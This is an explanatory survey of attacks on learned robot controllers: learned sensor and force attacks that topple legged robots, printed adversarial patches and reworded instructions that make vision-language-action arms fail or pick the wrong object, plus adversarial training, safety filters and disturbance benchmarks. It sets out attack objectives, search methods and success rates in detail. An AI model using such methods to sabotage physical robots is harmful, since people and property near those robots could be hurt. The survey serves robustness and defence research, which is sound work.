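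Part of the weakness may come from the task rather than the network. Shi and colleagues used the same method, limits and reward to attack a model predictive controller, which needs no training and repeatedly calculates the best next movements from equations of the robot's physics. The robot still fell in simulation. It was a different robot, the Unitree A1, so the result doesn't show which type of controller is more robust, but it does show that an error of 3 degrees can also defeat a controller without a neural network.

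Both descriptions of the Miki policy are accurate because they refer to different kinds of robustness. Its average-case robustness is excellent, but in the worst case, sensor errors of a natural size can make the robot fall. Average-case robustness matters more to someone sending the robot into a cave. Still, thousands of safe steps don't rule out a fall caused by a disturbance of ordinary size.

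### What randomisation changed

The Miki results don't show how much randomisation helped, because there was no version of that policy trained without it. Shi and colleagues compared two simpler policies that could see the terrain, one trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, and the other trained without them. They then trained an attacker against each and gradually lowered the attacker's maximum force until the robot stayed up.

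The policy trained with random pushes withstood larger forces, so randomisation helped. But the attacker could still make it fall with an unusual sequence of pushes, each within the 100-newton limit used in training.

A rough calculation shows how rarely training might include such a sequence. Suppose a fall requires seven suitable pushes in a row, about as many as the slower attacker needed against the simple policy, and one random push in ten is suitable. Seven in a row would then occur once in ten million attempts. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for the same robot that lasts about 590 million steps, equivalent to 136 days of walking. With five random pushes a second, that run would include the harmful sequence about six times, probably too few to affect the policy much.

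More simulation would help only slowly, because a sequence becomes ten times rarer with each additional push it requires. Training with disturbances that persist or vary smoothly would be a better way to broaden the distribution, but the designers would have to know which patterns to include.

Randomisation can also leave out simpler disturbances, such as sideways pushes. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained the simple policy only with pushes from roughly the front or back. An attacker soon found that the robot fell when pushed to the left. After they trained the policy against that attack, a second attacker found the same weakness on the right. Further training made the policy more resistant to pushes in both directions. An attacker can also find gaps that the designers don't know about.

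### Training against the attacker

Shi and colleagues then tried to repair the Miki policy. They trained an attacker that could use commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet, then resumed the policy's training. During this stage, a robot had a 5% probability of facing the attacker instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept the probability low because the attacker makes robots fall so easily that frequent attacks can teach a policy to move too cautiously.

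They then trained a new attacker against the improved policy and allowed orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The attacker couldn't make the robot fall in simulation or in the real world, even when an operator also disturbed the real robot. On a wet, slippery whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance, while the improved one stayed upright.

The robot lost little performance. Across four kinds of terrain, the change in its average error in following the speed command ranged from −0.006 to +0.008 metres per second. On rough ground, both the error and the average joint torque fell.

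This result is much better than the one Zhang, Chen and colleagues got in 2020, when they attacked a simulated hopper during half of its training steps. Starting from a trained policy and using a low share of attacks probably explain much of the difference.

The repair does not guarantee that the policy is robust. Shi and colleagues note that each training run tends to settle on one way of attacking, while a policy may have several weaknesses. The second attack found no remaining weakness with this search and this reward, but a different search might find one, as happened with the runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained in 2019.

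### Later attacks on legged robots

*Keep on Going* (2025) repeats the main comparison on a humanoid, the Unitree G1. The paper's attacker can alter the policy's sensor readings and actions, rescale and shift the terrain heights, and change the motors' strength. The random and learned disturbances were of the same kinds and had the same limits. The table gives the success rates in simulation.

| How the policy was trained | Random disturbances | Learned attack |
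|---|---|---|
| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| With domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Against a learned attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Randomisation raised the humanoid's success under random disturbances by 17 percentage points but gave no protection against the learned attack, whereas for ANYmal it at least raised the force an attacker needed. This may be because the humanoid attacker could disturb many more things at once. The table also records only success or failure at one limit, so it can't show whether the randomised policy would have withstood a slightly weaker attack.

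The attacker did not disturb the robot on flat ground but intervened briefly as it stepped onto the stairs, which was enough to make the robot fall. Selective attacks were also better for training. Policies trained under constant attack did worse in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with randomisation, while those trained under occasional attack lost less performance as the attacks grew stronger.

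Training against the attacker also helped the real humanoid with ordinary walking. Across 100 trials on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, the policy trained against the attacker succeeded 90 times and the one trained with randomisation 64 times. Nobody attacked the robot in these trials, so they measure average-case robustness. The 95.7% in the table is weaker evidence of worst-case robustness, because the policy and the attacker were trained together and a new attacker might have found other weaknesses.

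Two other papers support some of these findings. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped a two-legged robot respond more evenly to constant pushes of up to 30 newtons from different directions. An attacker also gains from choosing which inputs to change, as well as when to change them. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares two attacks with the same total budget on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot still reached its goal when the attack spread its changes over all the sensor readings, but it ran into hazards and never arrived when the attack concentrated them on readings from the front.

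Shi and colleagues did not attack the 208 terrain heights, which they expected to be vulnerable because there are so many of them. The attack in *Keep on Going* combines terrain heights with other disturbances, so the effect of terrain heights alone is unknown. *PROOF* (2026) proposes a fallback for walking policies when their terrain observations no longer resemble their training data.

Tests with random noise are still poor at revealing these weaknesses. When Ovinnikov and colleagues at ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, doubled the sensor noise in simulation, the success rate of their best policies fell by only 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how much of the terrain was difficult. But they report that rare, serious failures can persist in policies with high average performance.

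Their remedy lies between random and adversarial training. A separate network learns to predict which conditions will lead to tilting, folded legs or collisions, and training returns to those conditions more often. The method draws on disturbances that have already occurred at random and doesn't search for new ones. On the real robot, the lower legs hit something 63% less often than with another method that also adapts the training conditions. The researchers didn't test the policies against a learned attacker, so it is unknown whether they would withstand one.

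### Access to the robot's sensors

To change a robot's orientation estimate, an attacker must access its software or interfere with its sensors. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that four-legged robots depend heavily on sensors in their bodies and legs to estimate their own motion, so false readings can affect both navigation and balance. Software access is not always hard to get. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in the four-legged Unitree Go2 that let an attacker on a nearby network install code without logging in.

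AI coding agents wrote attack and defence programs for a simulated G1 humanoid, and each side revised its program after seeing the other's. The robot completed its three-metre walk in all eight runs without an attack or a defence, but failed in 30 of 40 runs with an attack and no defence. One attack gradually increased a false tilt reading. The defence rejected readings above 0.35 radians (20 degrees), but the smaller readings early in the attack passed this check and the robot fell. When the defending agent lowered the limit to 0.22 radians (about 13 degrees), the robot finished two of three runs.

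These limits are several times larger than the 3-degree error in the ANYmal attack, so such a filter would not detect it. But in the same experiments, some programs made the robot fall by sending competing commands to its motors. This supports Gleave's objection that anyone who can edit a robot's observations has easier ways to break it. For walking robots, the learned attacker is therefore more useful for finding natural failures than for predicting what criminals will do.

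### Correcting dangerous actions

According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), proving that a walking policy is safe "remains an open problem". One alternative to retraining the policy is to check each action before the robot carries it out. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter that replaces the policy's action *u*<sub>task</sub> with the closest action *u* that meets a safety condition:

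$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u_{task}-u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{d} Q(x,u,d)\;\ge\;\beta\big(V(x)\big)$$

*V*(*x*) is the smallest safety margin the robot can maintain from state *x* under the worst disturbances. The margin here is based on the height of the robot's body above the ground. *Q* is the corresponding margin if the robot takes action *u* while disturbance *d* acts on it. The function β sets how much of the margin must remain after each step, so the filter intervenes gently and early.

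Oh and colleagues tested the new filter on a simulated Go2, where a learned attacker could apply up to 50 newtons anywhere on the body and in any direction. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, 38% with a simpler filter that takes over only at the last moment, and 100% with the new filter. The paper doesn't describe what disturbances the unfiltered controller was designed to handle, so the 16% result is not a test of randomisation.

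With exact values of *V* and *Q*, the filter would provably keep the robot safe from any allowed disturbance if it started in a state where safety was possible. Those values are too hard to compute for a robot this complex, so neural networks estimate them and another network predicts the worst disturbance. The test used that disturbance network as the attacker, so the filter had an accurate prediction of every push.

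## Printed patches against general-purpose robot-arm policies

An attacker can mislead a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model by placing a printed pattern in its camera's view. The model chooses movements from camera images, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the robot's software or sensors.

Most tests of these patches use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects by following written instructions. It has four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks combine several steps and are usually the hardest.

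### How OpenVLA chooses a movement

OpenVLA, the model researchers have attacked most often, treats movement as a classification problem. At each step it predicts how far the gripper should move along three axes and turn about three axes, and whether it should be open or closed. It divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and selects the most probable bin for each, much as an image classifier selects a label.

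An attack normally has to move the output by many bins to make the arm fail. Choosing the neighbouring bin counts as a wrong label, but it changes the movement by only about 0.007, or 1/256 of the range. The camera shows where the gripper ended up, so the policy can correct the difference at the next step. Even a shift of one bin in the same direction at every step would do little. In the linear model of error build-up with *a* = 0.95, a constant error levels off at 20 times its size, so a one-bin error would level off at 20 bins, or 8% of the range of a single step.

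### Three objectives

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) defined their attacks in terms of the robot's movements. For each attack, they searched for a single patch that works across many recorded images, randomly skewing and rotating the images during the search, as in expectation over transformation.

The action-discrepancy objective pushes each movement towards the end of its range that is farthest from the correct value:

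$$\hat a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{256} p_{i,k}\, b_k \qquad\qquad L_{\text{discrepancy}} = \sum_i \big(\hat a_i - a_i^{\text{far}}\big)^2$$

Here *p<sub>i,k</sub>* is the probability the model gives to bin *k* for movement *i*, *b<sub>k</sub>* is the value of that bin, and *a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>far</sup> is the far end of the range. The attack minimises the squared distance. It averages over all the bins to get a usable gradient, because picking the most probable bin would not give one.

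The direction objective concerns only the gripper's path through space. If *a* is the correct change in position and *a′* is the change under attack, the attack minimises:

$$L_{\text{direction}} = \alpha\,\frac{a'\cdot a}{\lVert a'\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert} \;+\; \frac{\beta}{\lVert a'-a\rVert_2}$$

The first term is lowest when the gripper moves in exactly the opposite direction, and the second shrinks as the two movements grow further apart. The constants α and β set the balance between the two terms.

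The targeted objective makes the model output a movement that the attacker chooses. In the tests this movement was zero, so that the arm would stop moving along the chosen axes.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Wang and colleagues computed patches using the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Long tasks. They tested the patches on that version and on three others, each fine-tuned for a different group of tasks. They ran every task 50 times and placed the patch where it hid neither the robot nor any object.

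Without a patch, the models failed at 23.5% of the tasks on average. A patch of random noise raised this to 28.3%. The best action-discrepancy patch raised it to 100%, and the best direction patch to 89.7%. Targeted patches that stopped all movement through space also caused failure every time. Suppressing rotation about a single axis caused failure in only 67.6% of runs, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation.

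An ordinary attack on the classification, which only makes the correct bin less probable, caused failures in more than 99% of runs. The concern about neighbouring bins therefore mattered little for task failure in this setting, but it did matter for the size of the errors. When the attacks targeted a single axis, the ordinary one moved the output by 14.1% of the largest possible error, and the action-discrepancy attack moved it by 21.0%.

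Each policy attacked in simulation was fine-tuned on only ten tasks. The policies started from a model trained on a large pool of robot recordings, but these results don't show how a policy would behave under attack if its final training were equally broad.

Wang and colleagues also computed patches on the general version of OpenVLA, using recordings of real robots, and tested them on simulated robots. Their best patch again caused failure every time. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this result in *VLA-Hijack*. The same kind of patch made the four OpenVLA versions fail in 36% of runs on average, compared with 32% for random noise. Differences in where the patch was placed or how it was searched for might explain the gap, but the method clearly does not reliably produce 100% failure.

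For the physical test, Wang and colleagues put a patch in front of a real arm watched by one fixed webcam. The attack succeeded in more than 43% of 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. They give no failure rate for the same arm without a patch. In a later experiment without a patch, OpenVLA on another real arm failed in 28% of the trials of one task and 42% of another. If the 43% counts every failed trial, the patch may have caused only some of those failures.

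### Attacks that need less knowledge

The action-discrepancy attack requires the weights of the whole model and knowledge of how it encodes movements. The attack in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) needs only the encoders, which turn an image and an instruction into lists of numbers. It doesn't use correct actions, so it doesn't depend on what kind of robot the model controls or how the model outputs movements.

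The image encoder divides the picture into *N* small squares and describes each with a vector. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the vector for square *i* without the patch, *p<sub>i</sub>′* the vector with it, and *w<sub>j</sub>* the vector for word *j* of the *M* words in the instruction. The attack maximises a weighted sum of two quantities:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|$$

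The first quantity is large when a square's new vector resembles its old one no more than it resembles the others, and the constant τ sets how sharply this quantity separates similar vectors. The second is large when the patch changes how closely parts of the picture match the words. This attack made OpenVLA fail in every run, so attacking without any knowledge of the movements worked at least as well as attacking with full knowledge.

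The partial-observation attack by Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that defined the three objectives, assumes the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 camera frames of tasks that last up to 220 to 520 steps. It puts the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest, then searches for a pattern that draws this attention away from the named objects and makes the arm's path bend sharply. OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of runs on average when the attack used 30 frames, and in 58.7% when it used 10. The search took about 50 seconds. The attacker still needs access to the model's internals, including its attention.

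The same team printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it in a real arm's workspace, facing an overhead camera. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58% to 8%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so chance can't explain drops this large. But the team ran no trials with an ordinary printed picture in the patch's place, so the results don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of an unfamiliar object in the scene.

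Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made patches that look like ordinary pictures. They started with a natural image, partly covered it with noise, and let a diffusion model, a type of image generator, remove the noise over 200 steps. After each step they nudged the image in the direction *g<sub>t</sub>* that brought the robot closer to a chosen action:

$$z_{t-1} = \mathrm{Denoise}\big((1-w)\,z_t + w\,z_t^{\text{clean}}\big) - s\,g_t$$

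Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the generator's internal version of the patch, *s* is the size of the nudge, and *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>clean</sup> is what the same process would produce without an attack. The weight *w* of 0.2 keeps the result close to a natural picture. An attacker with the model's weights can compute *g<sub>t</sub>* directly. An attacker without the model's weights can estimate it by trying random variations and watching the model's actions, which took 204,800 queries per patch at the default setting. Patches made with this estimate caused OpenVLA to fail in 86.0% of runs and π0-FAST, a newer model, to fail in every run.

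Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, also used only the models' outputs to attack π0 and RDT, each of which controlled a two-armed robot. They wrapped a pattern around a ball slightly smaller than a tennis ball, so that it would face every camera. They searched for the pattern by trying pairs of opposite random changes, as in the billboard attack on driving models. The search took about a week. In simulation, average success fell by 31 to 40 percentage points. On a real robot, average success over five tasks fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT.

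In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) left the image unchanged and made small changes to the written instruction, such as misspelling a word. These changes sent the robot to a different goal more than 90% of the time on seven of nine model designs.

### Transfer between models

An attacker with no access to the target model must compute the patch on another model. The action-discrepancy patches transferred well between versions of OpenVLA but poorly to other designs. One that Fu and colleagues computed on OpenVLA caused failures in 97% of runs across the four OpenVLA versions, but in only 18% of runs on UniVLA and 13% on CronusVLA.

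Many of the patches in Wang and colleagues look like the joints of a robot arm, although the objectives don't specify this. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that a model's encoder also registers strong robot-like features at the patch's position. Fu and colleagues argue that a policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and that the patch takes the arm's place.

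Their attack, built on this idea, erases the encoder's response to the real arm and makes the patch's features match pictures of the arm and words such as "claw". The table shows failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO groups. All the optimised patches came from the same version of OpenVLA.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 5% | 8% |
| Random noise | 32% | 7% | 10% |
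| Plain picture of a robot arm | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Action discrepancy | 97% | 18% | 13% |
| Replacing the arm | 99.9% | 74% | 21% |

A plain picture of an arm harmed OpenVLA much more than noise did, which supports the explanation for that model. It barely affected the other two models, so a second arm in view is not enough to disrupt them. When Fu and colleagues removed the part of their UniVLA attack that erases the real arm, the attack lost nearly all of its effect.

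Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on what robot arms look like, because robot datasets are small compared with internet image datasets and an arm fills much of almost every picture. Pooling recordings from many laboratories adds different arms but few images without an arm in the expected place, so the training data may be less varied than it appears.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made patches that transferred more widely. They computed them on FastWAM, a world action model, which both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. They searched for patches that changed the internal signals just before the action output as much as possible. They also modelled how one flat patch looks from both a fixed camera and a wrist camera, including when objects cover part of it.

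The patch is 25 centimetres square, about the area of an A4 sheet, and lies under the object the robot has to move. It lowered the success rate from 93.0% to 24.3% for π0, from 96.3% to 49.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 98% or more to about 41% for two other world action models. The attackers used no information about these models except their names.

The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. When the same patch lay elsewhere on the table, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 75% to 86% of runs. In tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second one. The robot completed the whole task in about 3% of runs, but it handled the first object correctly in 87% of the failed runs.

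Patches that steer a robot to a particular wrong goal transfer less well between models than patches that just make it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested patches made for one variant of the InstructVLA model on other variants, and its best attack redirected the robot in only 8% to 12% of runs.

### Adversarial pattern or distraction?

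A large bright square can disturb a robot even if nobody optimised it, so the fairest measure of an attack is how much more it disrupts the robot than an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place. The last column of the table gives the share of the increase in failures that an unoptimised patch caused on its own.

| Experiment | Policy | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch | Share from distraction |
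|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 28.3% | 100% | 6% |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 29% |
| Han and colleagues | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 21% |
| Han and colleagues | π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% | 7% |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 19% |
| Xu and colleagues | π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 15% |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 12.5% | 50.8% | 19% |
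| Liu and colleagues | π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 75.8% | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.8% | 64.8% | 55% |

The optimised pattern accounts for at least 70% of the damage in all but one row. The exception is FastWAM, the model used to compute the patch, where random colours under the object did more than half of the damage. The effect of noise on OpenVLA also varies between experiments, from 5 to 21 points. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues could not always keep the patch from covering important objects.

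The control also shows that some attacks hardly work. Han and colleagues compared their method with an older targeted attack, adapted to need only the model's actions. The older attack made OpenVLA fail in 42.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary picture.

Yang and colleagues report no trials with a plain ball, so the ball experiment has no such control. A control could matter here, because ordinary changes to the scene lowered π0's success about as much as the attack did. With no adversarial object present, changing the lighting and materials and adding a few stray objects lowered success from 75.1% to 35.4%. The patterned ball on a tidy table lowered it to 36.4%.

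The evidence that the pattern itself matters is weaker for real arms than for simulated ones. Han and colleagues placed a printed patch in view of an arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm froze, resumed when they removed the patch, and froze again when they put it back. The repetition makes a coincidence unlikely, but they do not report the number of trials and did not test an ordinary picture for comparison.

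The best physical evidence comes from the redirection experiment, which used a GR00T-type policy, one of the newer designs. The robot was told to pick up a toy bee, and the attackers wanted it to pick up a watch instead. It picked up the bee in all 15 trials without a patch, but took the watch in 8 of 15 with a printed patch on the wall. A mere distraction might make the robot miss the bee, but would not normally make it choose the watch.

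The search for this patch recomputed its targets from the positions the robot reached under the current patch, much as the dirty-road attack recomputed the car's path. A simpler attack on the actions redirected the robot in 4 of 15 trials. There were too few trials to show that the recomputation helped, because a difference at least this large would occur about one time in four if the two patches were equally effective.

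### Did broader training, more cameras or longer plans help?

The experiments here conflict on whether broader pretraining makes a policy more robust. None isolates the effect of pretraining breadth, because the policies compared also differ in many other ways.

Xu and colleagues found π0 the hardest to attack, followed by OpenVLA-OFT and then OpenVLA. The first two use a wrist camera as well as a fixed one. Xu and colleagues suggest that π0 benefited from seeing wrist images throughout its pretraining, while OpenVLA-OFT inherited an encoder trained mostly on external views. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, π0 failed in 76% of attacked runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 51%. Their relative robustness seems to depend on the attack, so Xu and colleagues' result is weak evidence that π0's pretraining made it more robust.

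RDT's developers pretrained it on 46 robot datasets with more than a million recordings, then fine-tuned it on 6,000 two-armed demonstrations. Despite this broad pretraining, its success rate on tidy tables fell by more than half when the patterned ball was present. No plain ball was tested for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the adversarial pattern.

Yang and colleagues controlled which of π0's cameras could see the ball. On tidy tables, π0's success fell by 14.9 points when only the top camera saw it, by 21.3 when only the wrist cameras did, and by 39.9 when all three did, so extra cameras help only if the attacker can't reach all of them. The pattern did more damage through the wrist cameras than through the top camera, even though wrist cameras move with the arm and the pattern has to work from changing angles. This is probably because the policy depends on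 the wrist cameras for precise work.

Planning several movements at once did not prevent failure either. Every policy that Liu and colleagues attacked was vulnerable, including FastWAM, which outputs 32 movements at a time. π0-FAST also plans in sequences. A printed patch is still there when the robot takes its next image, so the next plan is also based on an altered view. A long plan also makes the robot wait longer before it can notice an error.

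CronusVLA, which was the most resistant to transferred patches, uses several past frames instead of one. That might make a policy less dependent on any single misleading view, but a static patch appears in every frame. The experiment also did not test a patch computed on CronusVLA itself, so its resistance may only reflect how different it is from OpenVLA.

None of these patch results is for π0.5, the successor to π0. They therefore leave open whether its broader training would change the outcome.

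### Faint changes to the whole image

The patches show that certain changes to their inputs can degrade these policies' performance, but a patch is small only in area and can change the pixels it covers by a large amount. Fu and colleagues note that some early attacks on vision-language-action models instead spread imperceptible noise over the whole image.

The toy model introduced earlier gives a reason to expect patch attacks to work. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image and contains 7,500 colour values. If an attacker changes each value by half the brightness range, which is easy to see, the model's output moves by 37.5. This is close to the shift of about 47 from changing all 150,528 values in the image by 8 brightness levels, which is barely visible.

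This is only a rough guide because real networks don't weight all parts of an image equally. The threat also differs in practice because altering every pixel by a chosen amount normally requires access to the camera's data, so Gleave's doubts about such attacks apply here too.

### Making the encoder less sensitive

Simple filters do little against the patches. When Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred each image before passing it to the policy, the partial-observation attack still caused failures in 79% to 80% of runs, compared with 81% without a filter.

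Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder instead. They looked for a new encoder *E* that describes a patched image in the same way as the original encoder *E*<sub>0</sub> describes the clean one:

$$\min_E\; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\alpha\,\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here *v* is a clean image, *v* ⊕ δ is the same image with the patch δ, and α is 0.5. The first term keeps the new encoder close to the old one on clean images, so the rest of the model needs no retraining. The researchers took the patches from the attack on the encoder while the attack was still running, and restarted it from random colours every 1,000 steps to expose the encoder to many different patterns.

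| Patch | Failures, original encoder | Failures, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Attack on the encoder | 100% | 65.8% |
| Action discrepancy | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Direction | 97.4% | 61.4% |

Xu and colleagues report that failures rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points when no patch was present. They rose by 5.3 points on the Object tasks and fell by 4.1 points on the Goal tasks.

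The retrained encoder almost completely removed the effect of random noise but only partly protected against optimised patches, which still made the robot fail in well over half of the runs. The protection extended to the action-discrepancy and direction attacks, which its retraining had not included. If the test patches were computed on the original encoder, an attacker who computed new ones on the retrained encoder could do more damage.

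The retrained model's failure rate also depended on the task. Under the attack on the encoder, it failed in 39.4% of runs on the Spatial tasks and 91.2% on the Long tasks. Small errors have more time to build up in the Long tasks, and the model often failed them even without an attack.

*CertVLA* (2026) aims for a guarantee rather than a lower failure rate. It assumes the attacker can set the pixels in one connected region of a camera image to any values, provided the region fits inside a square of a fixed size. This suits patches better than randomised smoothing does, because it limits the area changed rather than the amount of change. However, the limit applies to the patch's size in the image, so a small sticker can exceed it when the wrist camera moves close.

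## General-purpose robot policies under ordinary disturbances

A robot arm must also handle changes that nobody designed to mislead it, such as a bumped camera, a new tablecloth or an oddly worded request. Several recent benchmarks measure how well vision-language-action models handle such changes. Most alter the LIBERO tasks that researchers also used to test adversarial patches.

### Seven kinds of change

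LIBERO's 40 tasks are predictable. In the Spatial tasks, the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, and the tasks differ mainly in where the bowl starts. In the Object tasks, it puts one of ten groceries in a basket. The Goal tasks include opening a drawer and turning on a stove, and the Long tasks include putting two moka pots on the stove. Researchers usually fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of the same tasks, and several policies then succeed in more than 95% of runs.

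In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies while changing one of seven factors at a time. Without any changes, the policies succeeded in 91% of runs on average. The table shows the ten policies' average drop in success rate, in percentage points, and the success rates of three of them.

| What changed | Average loss | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
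| Camera position, distance or direction | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Image quality (blur, fog, glass distortion) | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Layout (extra objects or a moved target) | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| Textures of the table, walls or floor | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% |

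New lighting and backgrounds generally lowered the policies' success rates much less than a moved camera or a different starting pose did. One exception was the original OpenVLA, whose success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4% under new lighting.

In the layout tests, extra objects hardly affected five of the policies, but moving the target object sharply lowered success. Geometry may matter so much because the policies learned where the object usually is instead of how to find it.

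Wrist cameras explain much of the stability under new lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera's image, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. Success was close to zero when every camera was blacked out.

They also applied disturbances in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT. Let *s*₁₁ be the success rate with both disturbances, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with one, and *s*₀₀ the rate with neither. Their measure of interaction simplifies to:

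$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{11}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{00})^2}$$

If two disturbances each leave 80% of the successes and act independently, together they leave 64%, and Δ is zero. The measured Δ values were consistently negative, so the pairs did more damage than their separate effects predict. Similarly, the field-proven walking controller that Shi and colleagues attacked fell only when they combined disturbances. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a policy look more stable than it is.

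### How much of the instruction the policies use

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 15.6 points. To test whether the policy understood the new wording, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. Success barely changed on the Object tasks and fell substantially only on the Long tasks. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. Told to pick up the butter, the policy still picked up the alphabet soup, the object named in the original task. It seems to have inferred the task from the scene, so its stability under rewording is poor evidence that it understands language.

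Added text can still disrupt OpenVLA-OFT. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant clause to the original instruction, which lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5%. Five of the seven policies they tested kept 60% to 73% of their normal success rate. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found that some added text reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to below 2%, while repeating the instruction in other words left it at 95%. Evidently, a policy that makes little use of an instruction's meaning can still fail when the text has an unfamiliar form.

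Newer policies may depend more on the instruction. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies on 28 simulated tasks for one or two arms. ACT was trained from scratch, while π0.5 was pretrained on web and robot data. Even replacing the instruction with random English words hardly affected ACT. On two-arm tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its successes when the instruction was reworded, 72% when it was removed, 88% when it was replaced with one for another task, and 91% when it was replaced with random words.

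The 64% is a weakness, since the reworded instructions meant the same thing as the originals. The benchmark still counted only the original task as a success, so a robot that obeyed the new instruction would have been scored as a failure, and the 88% is therefore not a fault in itself.

### From barely visible to severe

Many of the changes in *LIBERO-Plus* are large. Some tests move the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, and others move it up to twice as far away, though some turn it by only 2 degrees. The average loss of 62 points therefore does not show how much a slight bump to the camera would reduce performance.

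Chen and colleagues applied 22 disturbances at three strengths each, in 93,800 simulated runs. Without a disturbance, the seven policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs. Averaged over all disturbances, they succeeded in 40% to 63%. Covering part of the image was the most harmful disturbance, leaving policies with 33% of their normal success on average. Errors in the reported gripper position were the next most harmful and left them with 39%. The table shows results for π0.5, the best policy overall, which succeeded in 97% of undisturbed runs.

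| Disturbance (mild / medium / strong) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (quality 90 / 50 / 20) | 74.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Random pixel noise (1% / 3% / 5% of the brightness range) | 74.0% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| Part of the image covered (10% / 20% / 40%) | 62.0% | 45.0% | 21.5% |
| Motion blur (5 / 9 / 15 pixels) | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Camera moved (up to 1 cm and 5° / 3 cm and 10° / 5 cm and 15°) | 68.5% | 46.0% | 31.5% |
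| Commands delayed (1 / 3 / 5 steps) | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| Extra objects (1 / 3 / 5) | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

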